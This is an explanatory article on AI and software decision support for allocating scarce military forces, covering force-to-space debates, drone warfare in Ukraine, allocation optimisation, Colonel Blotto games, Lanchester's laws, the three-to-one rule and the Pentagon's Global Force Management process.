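# AI decision support for allocating and deploying scarce military forces

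## Why a long front and few troops make a hard decision

A military decision support system is software that gathers data, produces options or estimates, and presents them to a person who decides. Among other things, staffs use it for allocation, which means dividing the available forces between places, tasks or commands. Allocation is hardest when there are too few troops for the ground, which is common. *Defense at Low Force Levels* (Biddle, Gray and colleagues, 1991), a study for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, pointed out that Pakistan had half as many troops as NATO to defend a frontier with India twice as long as the old border between the two Germanies. Ukraine has been holding a front of about 1,200 kilometres against a larger army. The United States, NATO, Ukraine, Russia and South Korea have all used or tested software that helps with part of this problem.

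A battalion has several hundred soldiers, sometimes close to a thousand. A brigade combines three to five battalions with artillery, engineers and supply troops, for a total of perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 people. A division combines several brigades and has 10,000 to 20,000 people. These are official strengths, and many units fall well below them in a long war. A sector is a stretch of front for which one unit is responsible, and frontage is the width of ground a unit holds. The force-to-space ratio is the number of troops or units per kilometre of front. The force ratio is attacking strength divided by defending strength in a sector. Staffs trained in the Soviet tradition make a wider comparison, called the correlation of forces. A reserve consists of units that a commander holds back to send where they turn out to be needed. A course of action is one candidate plan, stating which units do what,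 where and when.

### Spread, concentrate or hold back

In a hypothetical case, a defender has 20 battalions to cover 100 kilometres of front. The attacker also has 20 but chooses where to strike, and the ground there has room for nine of its battalions on a 10-kilometre stretch. The defender does not know which stretch the attacker will choose.

| Defender's course of action | Defending battalions on the attacked stretch | Force ratio there |
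|---|---|---|
| Spread all 20 evenly | 2 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Put five on each of the two likeliest stretches and spread the other ten | 5 if the guess is right, 1.25 if it is wrong | 1.8 to 1, or 7.2 to 1 |
| Spread 12 and keep eight in reserve | 1.2 at first, 9.2 once the whole reserve arrives | 7.5 to 1, falling to about 1 to 1 |

By an old rule of thumb, which many analysts dispute, an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage to break through. Under that rule, the even spread fails wherever the attack comes. Concentration works if the defender guesses the right sector. The reserve gives the defender the best final ratio but the worst initial one, so it works only if the defender notices the attack and the eight battalions arrive before the thin forward line gives way.

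Biddle and colleagues describe the contest as a race between an attacker who concentrates forces and a defender who concentrates in reply. Troops already at the front are of little use in this race because units in contact with the enemy have trouble disengaging, so the reserve has to move instead.

The same reasoning explains why thin fronts tend to favour attackers even when the two sides are equal. Suppose both armies in the example double, to 40 battalions each. If the defender spreads its battalions evenly, four now hold the attacked stretch, but the ground still has room for only nine attacking battalions in the first assault, so the force ratio drops from 4.5 to 2.25. The attacker's extra battalions wait behind the assault and can help only later.

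### Is there a minimum?

Before 1914, European officers tried to calculate how thin a front could be before it became too weak to hold, and their record is not encouraging. Alfred von Schlieffen, then chief of the German general staff, worked out that the French could man a line from Verdun to Dunkirk with about four men per metre, and thought a strong German right wing might break it. French planners calculated that a sweep through Belgium would thin the German line to two men per metre, and that a French attack would then cut it in half. They therefore discounted the possibility of such an invasion, which Germany launched in 1914.

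The modern form of the argument goes back to "The Ratio of Troops to Space", a 1960 essay by the British theorist Basil Liddell Hart, which Biddle and colleagues summarise. Liddell Hart noticed that numerical superiority was a poor guide to results. In 1915 German defenders with about 3,700 men per kilometre held off attackers who outnumbered them locally by five to one. In 1940 the Allies in France collapsed quickly before an army no stronger than their own. He attributed the difference to how densely the defenders held the front. In his account, a defence holds as long as it has enough troops to cover the ground with a "closely interwoven network of fire". With fewer, even a modest attack can get through.

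Liddell Hart held that the minimum density of troops needed to hold a front falls as weapons improve. By his figures, armies had around 12,000 men per kilometre in the Napoleonic Wars, while on the Eastern Front in the Second World War one division covered 32 kilometres. These figures are only roughly comparable because some include reserves and others do not. He also distinguished the density needed in a battle from the density needed across a whole theatre. The Confederate army defended its frontier with about 250 men per mile, although its battles took thousands per mile. An army can defend a theatre at the lower density if its reserves reach threatened places in time. In 1918 Allied reserves did so and contained the German breakthroughs. In 1940 the French front was weak in the Ardennes, and the central reserve was too small and immobile to contain the breakthrough there.

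In the 1980s the political scientist John Mearsheimer revived the idea for the debate about NATO's defence of West Germany, and most analysts in that debate settled on a minimum of about one division per 25 to 30 kilometres. The RAND study *Variables Affecting Central-Region Stability* (Davis, Howe and colleagues, 1989) examined this threshold under the name "operational minimum". NATO was already close to the figure, so a fixed minimum implied that the alliance could not safely cut its divisions, however many the Soviet Union cut.

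Biddle and colleagues concluded that no such fixed minimum exists. They wrote equations for the race between attacker and reserve, tested them in experiments with JANUS, a detailed combat simulation, and then varied the size of the armies. With both sides at a quarter of the limits in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, a Soviet attack gained less than a dozen kilometres. With the Soviet army at its full limit and NATO at half, the attack gained 115 kilometres, and if NATO also kept its old tactics, the Soviet army broke through outright. How the defender placed its troops could outweigh the numbers. In one run, an attacker with two thirds of the defender's strength broke through because the defender stood rigidly in a belt less than 20 kilometres deep.

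As troop density falls, the best deployment in the study's model keeps a larger share of troops in reserve, uses more of that reserve for counterattack, places the forward troops in greater depth and lets them give ground more readily. The study checks one simulation against another, uses data for the mechanised armies of 1988 and counts any breakthrough as total defeat, so its figures in metres and kilometres should not carry much weight. The case against a universal number of troops per kilometre still seems sound, because the number needed changed whenever the enemy's size or the defender's deployment changed.

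### What drones changed

The war in Ukraine has pushed troop densities far below anything in that debate. Trench Art's *Terrified & Alone, Ukraine's Few Infantry Mostly Spot Targets for Drones* (2025) reports a count by the analysts Rob Lee and Michael Kofman of as few as six Ukrainian infantry per kilometre in some sectors, where an army would normally put a battalion. NATO's supposed minimum works out to several hundred soldiers per kilometre. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a division's headcount includes gunners, drivers and cooks, but the drop is enormous even allowing for that.

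The front has moved slowly, although under the theory of a fixed minimum such a front should have become a fast war of manoeuvre. *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*, from the Institute for the Study of War, reports that Russian forces took 13.2 square kilometres a day across the entire theatre in 2025 and 2.9 a day in the first four months of 2026, excluding areas they had only infiltrated.

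The most likely reason is that Liddell Hart's network of fire no longer depends on riflemen in the line. ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, an interview with Lee, describes a forward line of drone teams instead of troops, and attributes 2% of Ukrainian casualties to small arms. Watling (2025) explains how this works in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*. Drones and other sensors make surprise difficult, so defenders can mine an expected route while the attackers are still assembling. Precision weapons are available at every level of command, which makes any concentration of troops an easy target. Because many of these weapons do not need a line of sight, troops in neighbouring sectors can fire across the boundary. In the invented case, the nine attacking battalions would face the two in front of them plus any fire that could reach them from neighbouring sectors. Ukraine has built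 a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which it systematically hunts Russian forces.

A small action near Pokrovsk in January 2025 shows how this affects where soldiers are placed. *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine* (Maurin, 2026), a French volunteer's account, compares two positions in the same tree line. The first was a large open trench whose location the Russians knew. Eight men went in and were out of action within a day, and the next four lasted less than ten minutes. A few hundred metres away, six men in two camouflaged holes held for ten days. More soldiers in the trench would mostly have added casualties. The case is narrow, as Maurin says, but it fits Watling's account of why concentration fails.

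A thin front still needs infantry. Watling attributes Russia's infiltration tactics, in which groups of two to five soldiers slip between Ukrainian positions, to the gaps left by a shortage of infantry. CEPA's *Trenches and Razor Wire* says that clearing out infiltrators still takes soldiers on the ground. The thin front has also survived partly because of its opponent. Watling describes Russian infantry as badly trained and Russian commanders as failing to exploit the openings they create, so a better army might do more with the same gaps.

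The defender now sees most attacks coming, which gives its reserves a head start, but the roads they must use are also under attack. Ukrainian drones reach 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* reports, and Russia has copied many of Ukraine's drone methods. A plan that relies on eight battalions arriving as reinforcements therefore needs an estimate of how many will get there. Dividing drone teams between sectors has also become an allocation problem. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) finds both armies arguing internally over who commands which depth of the battlefield, and how independent drone units relate to the ground commander whose sector they cover.

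### Three different decisions

People use the word "deployment" for choices that have little in common beyond the shortage behind them.

A ministry or national headquarters distributes forces between theatres. The process takes months, and a brigade sent to one continent cannot act as a quick reserve for another. The data are mostly administrative. A planner needs to know each unit's readiness, meaning its reported ability to perform its mission given its people, equipment and training. The planner then does the sourcing, which means finding a specific unit to meet a commander's request. In US usage, "allocation" also has a narrower, formal meaning: the temporary transfer of forces to a command by the Secretary of Defense. Software can show which units are available and what sending one would leave uncovered, but deciding which region matters more is a political judgement.

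In the problem of the 20 battalions, a field commander decides where to place units along a front, sometimes within hours. The decision depends on terrain, roads and, above all, what the enemy is about to do. It is the most mathematical of these choices and the most exposed to deception, since the enemy is trying to mislead whoever collects the data.

Replacing people with sensors is slower, usually requires budgets and construction, and is easily mistaken for a purely technical purchase. Cameras, radars and ground sensors can improve the odds of seeing an attack, but they cannot hold ground, so they substitute for troops only if someone is close enough to respond to the alarm. Once the sensors are in place, commanders tend to give the freed soldiers other work. If the system then fails, that stretch of the front has neither warning nor defenders. A fault shared by many sensors can also leave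 many kilometres unwatched at once, far more than one sleeping sentry would.

### From data to decision

Whichever of these decisions it serves, a decision support system works through some part of the same chain.

| Step | What happens | Usual techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Units report position, strength and supplies; sensors report on the enemy | Databases; machine learning that picks out vehicles in images |
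| Estimate the situation | Staff and software judge where the enemy is, how strong, and what may come next | Statistical models, machine learning; language models that condense reports |
| Generate options | Staff or software draft several courses of action | Optimisation; language models |
| Evaluate options | Each course of action runs against one or more enemy plans | Simulation, combat equations |
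| Recommend | The system ranks the options and displays them | Scoring rules; language models that write the explanation |
| Decide | A commander accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation | Human judgement |

Optimisation here means searching for the best division of forces within stated limits, such as 20 battalions and a minimum of one per sector. Simulation means computing step by step how a fight might go. Machine learning finds patterns in past examples, so it is good at recognising a tank in a photograph but much less dependable when an enemy plan resembles nothing in those examples. Language models, trained on large amounts of text, can draft a readable plan in seconds, but another program or a person has to check whether the units in it can cover the distances in time.

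Few systems cover the entire chain. A live digital map stops after the first two steps. The program that Biddle and colleagues wrote in 1991 started at the third step. It took the size of both armies from a data file, searched for the defender's best mix of forward troops, depth and reserves, and calculated the ground lost. It ran on a personal computer and used no machine learning.

If a brigade reports 3,000 soldiers but has 1,800, every later step in the chain inherits the error, though a commander who knows the brigade may catch it. Assumptions inside the evaluation step are harder to catch. According to Biddle and colleagues, RAND's combat model CAMPAIGN used a threshold in the defender's force-to-space ratio to help determine whether a breakthrough succeeded. A planner who used the model to find out how far NATO could cut its divisions would have found a minimum density because the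 programmers had built one in.

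## The mathematics of dividing forces between sectors

A three-sector example, small enough to check by hand, shows how much a plan can depend on one assumption. A planner scores the importance of sectors A, B and C at 5, 3 and 2. Intelligence officers expect nine attacking battalions in A, six in B and three in C. The planner assumes that a sector holds if attackers outnumber defenders there by no more than three to one. Sector A then needs three battalions, B two and C one, so six battalions can hold the whole front.

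### The problem as an integer programme

Integer programming is a standard method for finding the best plan when the answer must be in whole numbers. The planner specifies what the computer may vary, what it should maximise and which limits it must respect. Below, x is the number of battalions in a sector, and h is 1 if the sector holds and 0 if it falls.

```
maximise     5hA + 3hB + 2hC

subject to   3xA ≥ 9hA
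             3xB ≥ 6hB
             3xC ≥ 3hC
             xA + xB + xC ≤ 6
             xA, xB, xC are whole numbers, zero or more
             hA, hB, hC are each 0 or 1
```

Under the first limit, hA can equal 1 only if A has at least three battalions, because three times their number must be at least nine. With six battalions, the best plan puts three in A, two in B and one in C, for a value of 10.

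With five battalions, the defender cannot hold all three sectors. The best plan is 3-2-0, which holds A and B for a value of 8. A common shortcut ranks the sectors by value per battalion, which puts C first at 2 points, then A at about 1.7 and B at 1.5. A planner following that ranking secures C and then A, leaving one battalion idle because B needs two, for a total value of 7.

A planner can work through three sectors without a computer, but the number of possible plans grows quickly as battalions and sectors are added. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (2026) states that the number of ways to divide N battalions among k sectors equals the number of ways to choose k − 1 items from N + k − 1. Six battalions and three sectors give 28 plans. The earlier case of 20 battalions on a 100-kilometre front, divided into ten sectors, gives 10,015,005.

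*Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (Slavík and Švígler, 2026) proves that a broad family of these problems, with a fixed force and a known enemy in each sector, is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This matters less for allocating battalions, which come in small whole numbers, because the paper also gives an exact algorithm for whole numbers that stays manageable as long as the force is not enormous.

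A simple method of this kind takes the sectors one at a time and records the most value that each number of battalions can hold so far. After C and B, the record is 2 points for one battalion, 3 for two and 5 for three. When A is added, a plan for five battalions can either leave A out and keep 5 points, or assign three battalions to A and use the other two as well as possible, for 5 + 3 = 8. For 20 battalions and ten sectors, the record has about 200 entries, whereas there are ten million possible plans. Programs that search over plans for real battalions also have to handle routes and timing, which makes the search much larger.

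Slavík and Švígler also found that, under some assumptions about how losses grow, at least one best plan gives every sector, with at most one exception, either all the troops it can use or none. The 3-2-0 plan follows this pattern. Commanders may find it hard to accept because it leaves C empty when a token force could go there.

### Changing one number

Suppose defenders can withstand odds of only 2.5 to 1. A now needs 3.6 battalions, B 2.4 and C 1.2, which round up to four, three and two. Lowering the assumed ratio by a sixth therefore raises the requirement from six battalions to nine. Rounding accounts for more than half of the increase, since the unrounded total is 7.2, but real battalions don't divide neatly either.

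Both ratios come from the 2024 edition of FM 5-0, the US Army's planning manual, as reproduced in Military History Online's *Mastering the Correlation of Forces*. The planning ratio is one defender to three attackers when the defender holds a prepared or fortified position, and one to 2.5 when the defender holds a hasty one. In the example, the difference between six battalions and nine could depend on whether the troops had time to dig in.

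A commander who has only six battalions and does not know about the change is worse off, because the 3-2-1 plan puts every sector at exactly three to one, and at a true limit of 2.5 all three fall. Placing the same battalions 4-0-2 would have held A and C for a value of 7. Optimised plans tend to have this weakness because the solver removes every battalion that the assumptions make unnecessary, and those battalions would have covered an error in the assumptions. A planner can easily guard against this by rerunning the programme with different ratios to see where the answer jumps. Here the requirement rises from six battalions at three to one to nine at 2.5, but only to ten at two to one, so the main thing to check is whether the defence can withstand three to one.

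### When the forecast is wrong

If the 18 attacking battalions instead arrive as 3-6-9, a defender using the 3-2-1 plan has two more battalions than needed in A and loses C, where the attackers outnumber the defenders nine to one.

A reserve deals with this. The defender puts one battalion forward in each sector and holds three back. Against 9-6-3, the defender sends two of the three to A and one to B. Against 3-6-9, one goes to B and two to C. The front holds in both cases if the defender sees the attack and the reserve arrives in time. The reserve alone can't hold against 0-9-9, because B and C each need two more battalions and the reserve has only three. But the battalion in A faces no enemy, and if it can move as well, the front holds.

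With five battalions in reserve instead of three, eight in all, the defender could hold against every possible division of the 18 attackers. If the defender could not move battalions once the attack began, it would need 18 for the same guarantee, six in each sector, because the whole attack might fall on any one sector.

Planners have two standard ways to choose a plan under this kind of uncertainty. With robust optimisation, they choose the plan whose worst result across a list of possible attacks is best. With stochastic optimisation, they give each attack a probability and choose the plan with the best average result.

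| Deployment of six battalions (A-B-C) | Value held against 9-6-3 | Against 3-6-9 | Against 0-9-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-2-1, nothing moves | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 3-3-0, nothing moves | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1-1-1 and three in reserve, which arrive in time | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 1-1-1 and three in reserve, which arrive too late | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Among the deployments that cannot move, the robust choice is 3-3-0, which leaves C undefended from the start but never holds less than 8. The stochastic choice depends on the probabilities. If the planner gives the forecast attack of 9-6-3 a 60% chance and the other two 20% each, 3-2-1 averages 8.6 and is the better plan. If the chances are 30%, 30% and 40%, its average drops to 7.4 and 3-3-0 is better.

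Relying on the reserve can also be a gamble. Against the forecast attack, the reserve holds 10 if it arrives in time and 2 if it does not, so it beats a certain 8 only if the chance of arriving in time is above 75%. Because drones now attack the roads behind the front in Ukraine, that probability may be the most important number in the problem, and it cannot be derived from the calculation above.

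A robust plan is only as sensible as the list of attacks it is designed against. If the list contains every possible division of the 18 attackers, no fixed deployment can guarantee more than 5, and guaranteeing 5 requires putting all six battalions in A and abandoning the rest of the front. Few commanders would do this, even though the mathematics is correct. But a list that is too short may leave out the attack the enemy makes.

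Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, offer some evidence about how many scenarios the list needs. They simulated the placement of 20 military assets at five locations in the Indo-Pacific and found that 5 to 20 well-chosen scenarios captured most of the benefit of planning with scenarios. A greedy rule, which simply picks the highest value, left parts of the region uncovered and reduced what they call posture efficiency by 25.1%. When they simulated an enemy that planted misleading signs of where it would strike, the robust planner was, by their measure, up to 158% more efficient than an optimiser that treated the signs as genuine. The researchers designed the enemy in these tests themselves, so the direction of the results is more informative than their size.

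### An opponent who adapts

So far the attack has been a forecast that does not depend on the defence. A real attacker studies the defence and picks the pattern of attack that does the most damage. The French mathematician Émile Borel described such a game in 1921, now known as Colonel Blotto. Two commanders divide their forces between several battlefields without seeing each other's choice, and the larger force on each battlefield wins its value. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (Afiouni, Černý et al., 2025) explains that each player would like to win a battlefield barely or lose it badly, because wide victories and narrow defeats waste troops.

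A fixed plan is usually poor in such a game, because an enemy who works it out can avoid the strong points and win the others by a small margin. The solution is normally a mixed strategy, which is a random choice among several plans, each with a chosen probability. When neither side can improve its average result by changing its own strategy alone, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

A simple example has one unit and two sites, worth 3 and 2. The attacker strikes one site, and the unit saves that site if it is there. A commander who always guards the first site will lose the second, a loss of 2, and one who always guards the second will lose the first, a loss of 3. The best fixed choice is therefore to guard the first site and lose 2.

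Now suppose the commander guards the first site with probability p. The expected loss is 3(1 − p) from an attack on the first site and 2p from an attack on the second. The two are equal when 3 − 3p = 2p, so p = 0.6, and the expected loss is 1.2 wherever the attacker strikes. Any other probability gives the attacker a better target. At p = 0.7, the expected loss from an attack on the second site rises to 1.4. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes the less valuable site 60% of the time, because the other one is better guarded.

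This works only if the attacker has to choose without seeing where the unit is. If the attacker can check with a drone first, it always strikes the empty site, and the randomising commander loses 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 on average, which is worse than the 2 that a fixed guard loses. The figure of 1.2 is also an average over many nights. A commander who expects one attack will lose 0, 2 or 3, and may reasonably care more about avoiding a loss of 3 than about the average.

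The three-sector problem also becomes a Blotto game. Under the three-to-one rule, each defending battalion offsets three attacking ones, so six defenders and 18 attackers are evenly matched. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, set out the known solution for evenly matched armies, assuming that forces can be divided into any fraction. The number of troops a player sends to a battlefield is equally likely to be anything from zero to twice that battlefield's share of the total value, multiplied by the player's total force. In the example, the attacker would send between 0 and 18 battalions to A, up to 10.8 to B and up to 7.2 to C, always totalling 18.

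Against an attacker who plays this way, each defending battalion adds five sixths of a point wherever it goes, until that sector is certain to hold. Six battalions therefore hold at most 5 of the 10 points on average, whereas they held all 10 when the attack was known in advance. The defender cannot recover the difference by randomising. Putting all six battalions in A guarantees the maximum of 5, because A is worth exactly half of the total.

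Suppose the weaker army has two thirds of the enemy's strength and no battlefield is worth more than a third of the total value. In the solution, it leaves each battlefield empty a third of the time rather than thinning out everywhere in proportion. When it does fight for a battlefield, it chooses how many troops to send in the same way as the stronger army. It wins a third of the total value on average.

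### Solving larger games

This solution fails when the armies are more unequal or one sector is worth too much, because no deployment within the weaker side's budget produces the right pattern of random numbers. Researchers had worked on the game for a century before Bichler and Ghosh published the first efficient method for approximating an equilibrium with any budgets and any sector values, provided both sides value each sector equally. They used ChatGPT to help improve the algorithm's running time.

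Bichler and Ghosh also show that solving such a game by rounding can produce a strategy that an opponent can exploit. Software often restricts each side to a grid of allowed allocations, say multiples of ten soldiers, and finds the exact equilibrium on the grid. In their example with two battlefields, a player who uses an allocation off the grid gains a twelfth of the total value, however fine the grid is. This happens because a grid strategy uses certain exact numbers with some regularity, and an opponent who sends very slightly more turns every tie into a win. The problem is smaller for whole battalions, because an opponent can't send a fraction of one. Allocations of soldiers, drones or artillery shells are closer to the continuous case.

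Afiouni and colleagues made the game more realistic by putting a second contest inside each battlefield, where both sides choose tactics after the troops arrive. They compared two ways of solving it. The first is a linear programme, which is like the integer programme above but allows fractions, here probabilities. The second is online learning, in which two copies of a program play each other many times and shift probability towards the choices that would have done better. Their average play approaches an equilibrium. With 35 battlefields and 125 soldiers against 70, the linear programme took 80 minutes and the learning method took two minutes. With 50 battlefields and 200 soldiers against 100, the linear programme had not finished after seven hours, while the learning method took a little over two and a half hours.

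They also studied a version for security work, in which only the defender has forces to divide and the result depends only on the worst-defended place. If the forces can be split finely and protection improves smoothly as they increase, the best allocation is fixed and the defender does not need to randomise. The unit guarding two sites had to randomise because it could not be at both at once, whereas patrol hours can be divided between them.

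All of this assumes that one side's gain equals the other's loss, which isn't true if a sector matters a great deal to one side and little to the other. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* proves that an approximate equilibrium can then be hard to compute even with only two battlefields. A bigger limitation for military use is that both players in a Blotto game commit all their forces at once, so neither holds a reserve. In the three-sector example, the reserve helped the defender more than any other choice.

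### Lanchester's square law

Every calculation so far has assumed that a sector holds at three to one and falls just above that ratio. The usual theory behind such numbers comes from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who published it in 1916. Mikhail Osipov had worked out a similar theory in Russia a year earlier.

Let x and y be the number of fighters on each side. In a fight with aimed fire at a distance, everyone can shoot at once, so each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

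```
dx/dt = −a·y        dy/dt = −b·x
```

The coefficient a is the rate at which one fighter on side y puts members of side x out of action, and b is the reverse. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dx/dy = ay/bx, or b·x·dx = a·y·dy. Integrating this shows that bx² − ay² stays constant throughout the fight. If it is positive, side x still has fighters when side y has none. The strength of a force is therefore proportional to the effectiveness of each fighter and to the square of their number.

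Lanchester's square law favors concentration because a force's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. Suppose 100 fighters face 100 equally good opponents who have split into two groups of 50, and fight one group at a time. After defeating the first group, they have √(100² − 50²), or about 87, survivors. After defeating the second, they have √(7,500 − 2,500), or about 71. If the two groups had fought together, the two sides would have destroyed each other.

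Lanchester's second law covers fights in which a side cannot use all its fighters at once, such as a series of duels with swords. Each side's losses are then proportional to x times y. If the fighters are equally effective, both sides lose the same number, so the 100 beat the first 50, have 50 left, and run out at the same moment as the second group, which means that concentration gains nothing. This linear law also describes fire into an area, because shells hit more people when there are more soldiers in the area. On Ukraine's front, the linear law may be the closer fit for any group that drones can find, such as the men in the exposed trench near Pokrovsk.

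The RAND study *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat* (Davis, 1995) applies the square law to the three-to-one rule. If both sides lose the same fraction of their strength when the attacker has three times the numbers, each defender must be nine times as effective as each attacker. Cover, prepared positions and the choice of ground have to provide that entire advantage.

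### One sector and a whole front

Davis's main question was whether a rule that is true in one sector is also true for a whole theatre. It generally is not, because an attacker does not spread forces evenly. In Davis's nominal case, the attacker makes the main effort on a fifth of the front, keeps two thirds as many forces as the defender on the rest, and both sides hold a third of their forces in reserve. If three to one is the break-even point in each sector, the attacker breaks even across the theatre with an overall advantage of only 1.6 to 1, which gives an advantage of more than five to one on the main sectors.

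A defender who can hold a sector when outnumbered three to one cannot assume that six battalions will hold the whole front against 18. They will hold only if they are in the right places or can get there in time.

The gap between the two levels depends on how fast units can move. If the battle lasts long enough for the defender to commit reserves and shift troops from quiet sectors, the attacker's concentration loses its effect and the attacker again needs a higher overall ratio. Davis thought moving forces between sectors could easily take ten times as long as committing the reserve, because of terrain, supply and arguments between commanders. Inside one sector, a single commander can often move units in time, and the three-to-one rule may then apply at several levels from the battalion upwards. In mobile warfare, where defenders have no prepared ground, Davis's break-even ratio for a theatre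 falls to 0.8 or 0.9, so an outnumbered attacker can do well.

Davis said he used the square law because it made the algebra tractable. His results on concentration and timing are probably more reliable than the particular ratios.

### What real battles show

Historians have daily figures for only a few large battles. One is Iwo Jima in 1945, where J. H. Engel reported in 1954 that the square law matched American strength. Stymfal (2022) repeated the work in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima* and measured the fit with R², a score that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a formula no better than the plain average. The square law scored 0.994. However, the linear law scored 0.90, a third law in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers scored 0.94, and many formulas in between scored above 0.99. The test is also easy to pass because it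 compares total American strength, which changes smoothly from day to day, and takes Japanese strength from the model itself.

Daily numbers are available for both armies at Kursk, the German offensive of 1943. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that none of the basic laws fits either battle particularly well and that none is consistently better than the others. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reviews an analysis by Lucas and J. A. Dinges that counted only the troops who fought at Kursk each day. The linear law scored 0.62 and the square law 0.29. When Lucas and Dinges split the battle into phases, such as the attack on prepared defences and the withdrawal, every law improved to about 0.8. A model that ignored troop numbers and used the average loss rate of each phase also scored about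 0.8, so the type of fighting evidently explained more than the number of troops did.

Pincombe and colleagues found a more basic problem with the square law, which assumes that more soldiers produce more fire. For most of the battle, the weight of small-arms ammunition that the Germans used each day had no connection with how many Germans were fighting. A side's losses followed its own troop numbers more closely than the enemy's. One proposed explanation is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavier losses, but Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this accounts for the whole pattern. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) proposes a replacement for the square law and reports that the original often fits the data from Kursk and Iwo Jima worse than the plain average would.

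None of this refutes the case for concentrating forces, but when a computer model predicts 71 survivors out of 100, that figure has no historical basis.

The three-to-one rule has a simpler test, which is to count who won. The 2014 edition of FM 6-0, another US Army manual, stated that defenders have historically had a better than 50% chance of defeating an attacker about three times as strong. The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019), by the historian Christopher Lawrence, calls the claim "patently false". The evidence is in a companion article, in which the Dupuy Institute sorts 672 division-level engagements between 1904 and 1991 by force ratio. Most of them fall in these rows:

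| Force ratio, attacker to defender | Attacker won | Engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.99 | 42% | 77 |
| 1.00 to 1.49 | 55% | 150 |
| 1.50 to 1.99 | 59% | 123 |
| 2.00 to 2.49 | 71% | 56 |
| 2.50 to 2.99 | 83% | 53 |
| 3.00 to 3.49 | 69% | 48 |
| 3.50 to 3.98 | 77% | 30 |
| 4.06 to 5.87 | 65% | 66 |

Attackers with more than twice the defender's strength won more often than those near parity, so numbers clearly help, but the win rate does not jump at three to one. The drop from 83% to 69% may well be chance, because each row has only about 50 engagements. Even so, a planning program that used these percentages as given would rate a defender as safer when outnumbered 3.2 to 1 than when outnumbered 2.7 to 1.

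In older battles even the general trend is hard to find. The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019) finds that attackers whose strength ranged from half the defender's to nearly equal won 54% of the time, while those with 2 to 2.44 times the defender's strength won 50%. Part of the reason is that commanders attack when they expect to win, so an army that attacked while outnumbered usually had some other advantage, such as training, morale or position. The same selection affects the modern figures. They cover only attacks that someone thought worth making, so they don't give a defender's chance of holding against whatever force arrives.

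Lawrence objects to using the three-to-one rule as a prediction. In The Dupuy Institute's *The Source of the U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019), he accepts it as a rough guide for positioning forces before anyone knows how the enemy will attack. Even for that purpose, counting battalions treats fresh and exhausted units as equal, so Ukrainian and Russian staffs weight their units with combat-potential scores.

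Davis cites detailed simulations by Hans Hoffmann and others in Germany, which suggested that a battle at the break-even ratio ends in a clear win for one side rather than a stalemate, and that which side wins is close to a coin toss. This qualification changes the three-sector example more than any other, because the 3-2-1 plan puts all three sectors at exactly that ratio. If the battles are independent, the plan that was supposed to hold the whole front does so one time in eight, and its average value is 5 instead of 10.

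## How the Pentagon allocates forces worldwide: ORION and the digital orders book

Planners who divide forces between regions have no formula like the three-to-one rule for how many battalions will deter a war in Europe or reassure an ally in the Pacific. When deterrence works, there is no battle from which to derive one. The US Department of Defense instead relies on a procedure in which military staffs argue about risk and the Secretary of Defense decides.

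The department calls this procedure Global Force Management. War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Military's Force-Management Tug-of-War* describes it as a classified set of processes dating from around 2005. Donnelly (2025), in an introduction for officers, lists assignment, allocation and apportionment among the system's parts. Assignment places a unit under a combatant command, a headquarters responsible for a region such as Europe or a function such as transport, until further notice. Allocation temporarily lends the unit to another command. Apportionment sets how many units war planners may assume they will get. The shortage shows up day to day in allocation, because allocation deals with particular units and dates.

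### One request, from submission to order

The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sets out the allocation process in a manual, CJCSM 3130.06E. The current edition is dated 12 May 2026. For example, the command responsible for Europe might request an air defence battalion for nine months from October.

The request first goes through validation, which checks whether it is a proper request for forces. Under the manual, this check deliberately ignores whether any unit is available. If the staff rejected every request that the services could not fill, recorded demand would shrink to match supply, and the Secretary would never see what the department was turning down. An "unavailable" battalion is also often just doing something else, and the Secretary has to decide whether that other task matters more. According to the manual, demand has historically exceeded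 supply, so validation recognises a need but does not guarantee that forces will be sent.

The request also receives a priority relative to the others, but priorities alone do not determine the allocation. If planners filled requests strictly in priority order, one large request could use up units that would have met several slightly less urgent ones. The same sort of shortcut left a battalion idle in the three-sector example.

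The services (the Army, the Air Force and so on) then nominate units. In the invented case, the Army has four air defence battalions to consider.

| Battalion | Capability | Readiness | Availability | Current employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | Suitable | Ready | Due for rest and repairs until March | At home, just back from the Middle East |
| 20th | Suitable | Short of trained crews | Free in October | At home |
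| 30th | Suitable | Ready | Committed until next summer | In the Pacific |
| 40th | Cannot intercept ballistic missiles | Ready | Free in October | At home |

A computer searching for a battalion that meets every condition would find none. The Army could still send the 10th without its rest, rush the 20th through training, or offer the 40th for part of the job. The Secretary could also take the 30th from the Pacific. All of these options have drawbacks, which is why the process includes statements of risk. The European command explains what could happen if no battalion arrives, the Pacific command explains what could happen if it loses the 30th, and the Army explains how cancelling the 10th's rest would affect that battalion next year.

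The Joint Staff turns all this into a recommendation. Under US law, only the Secretary of Defense can transfer assigned forces between commands, and the Secretary approves, changes or rejects the recommendation. A published order then directs the move.

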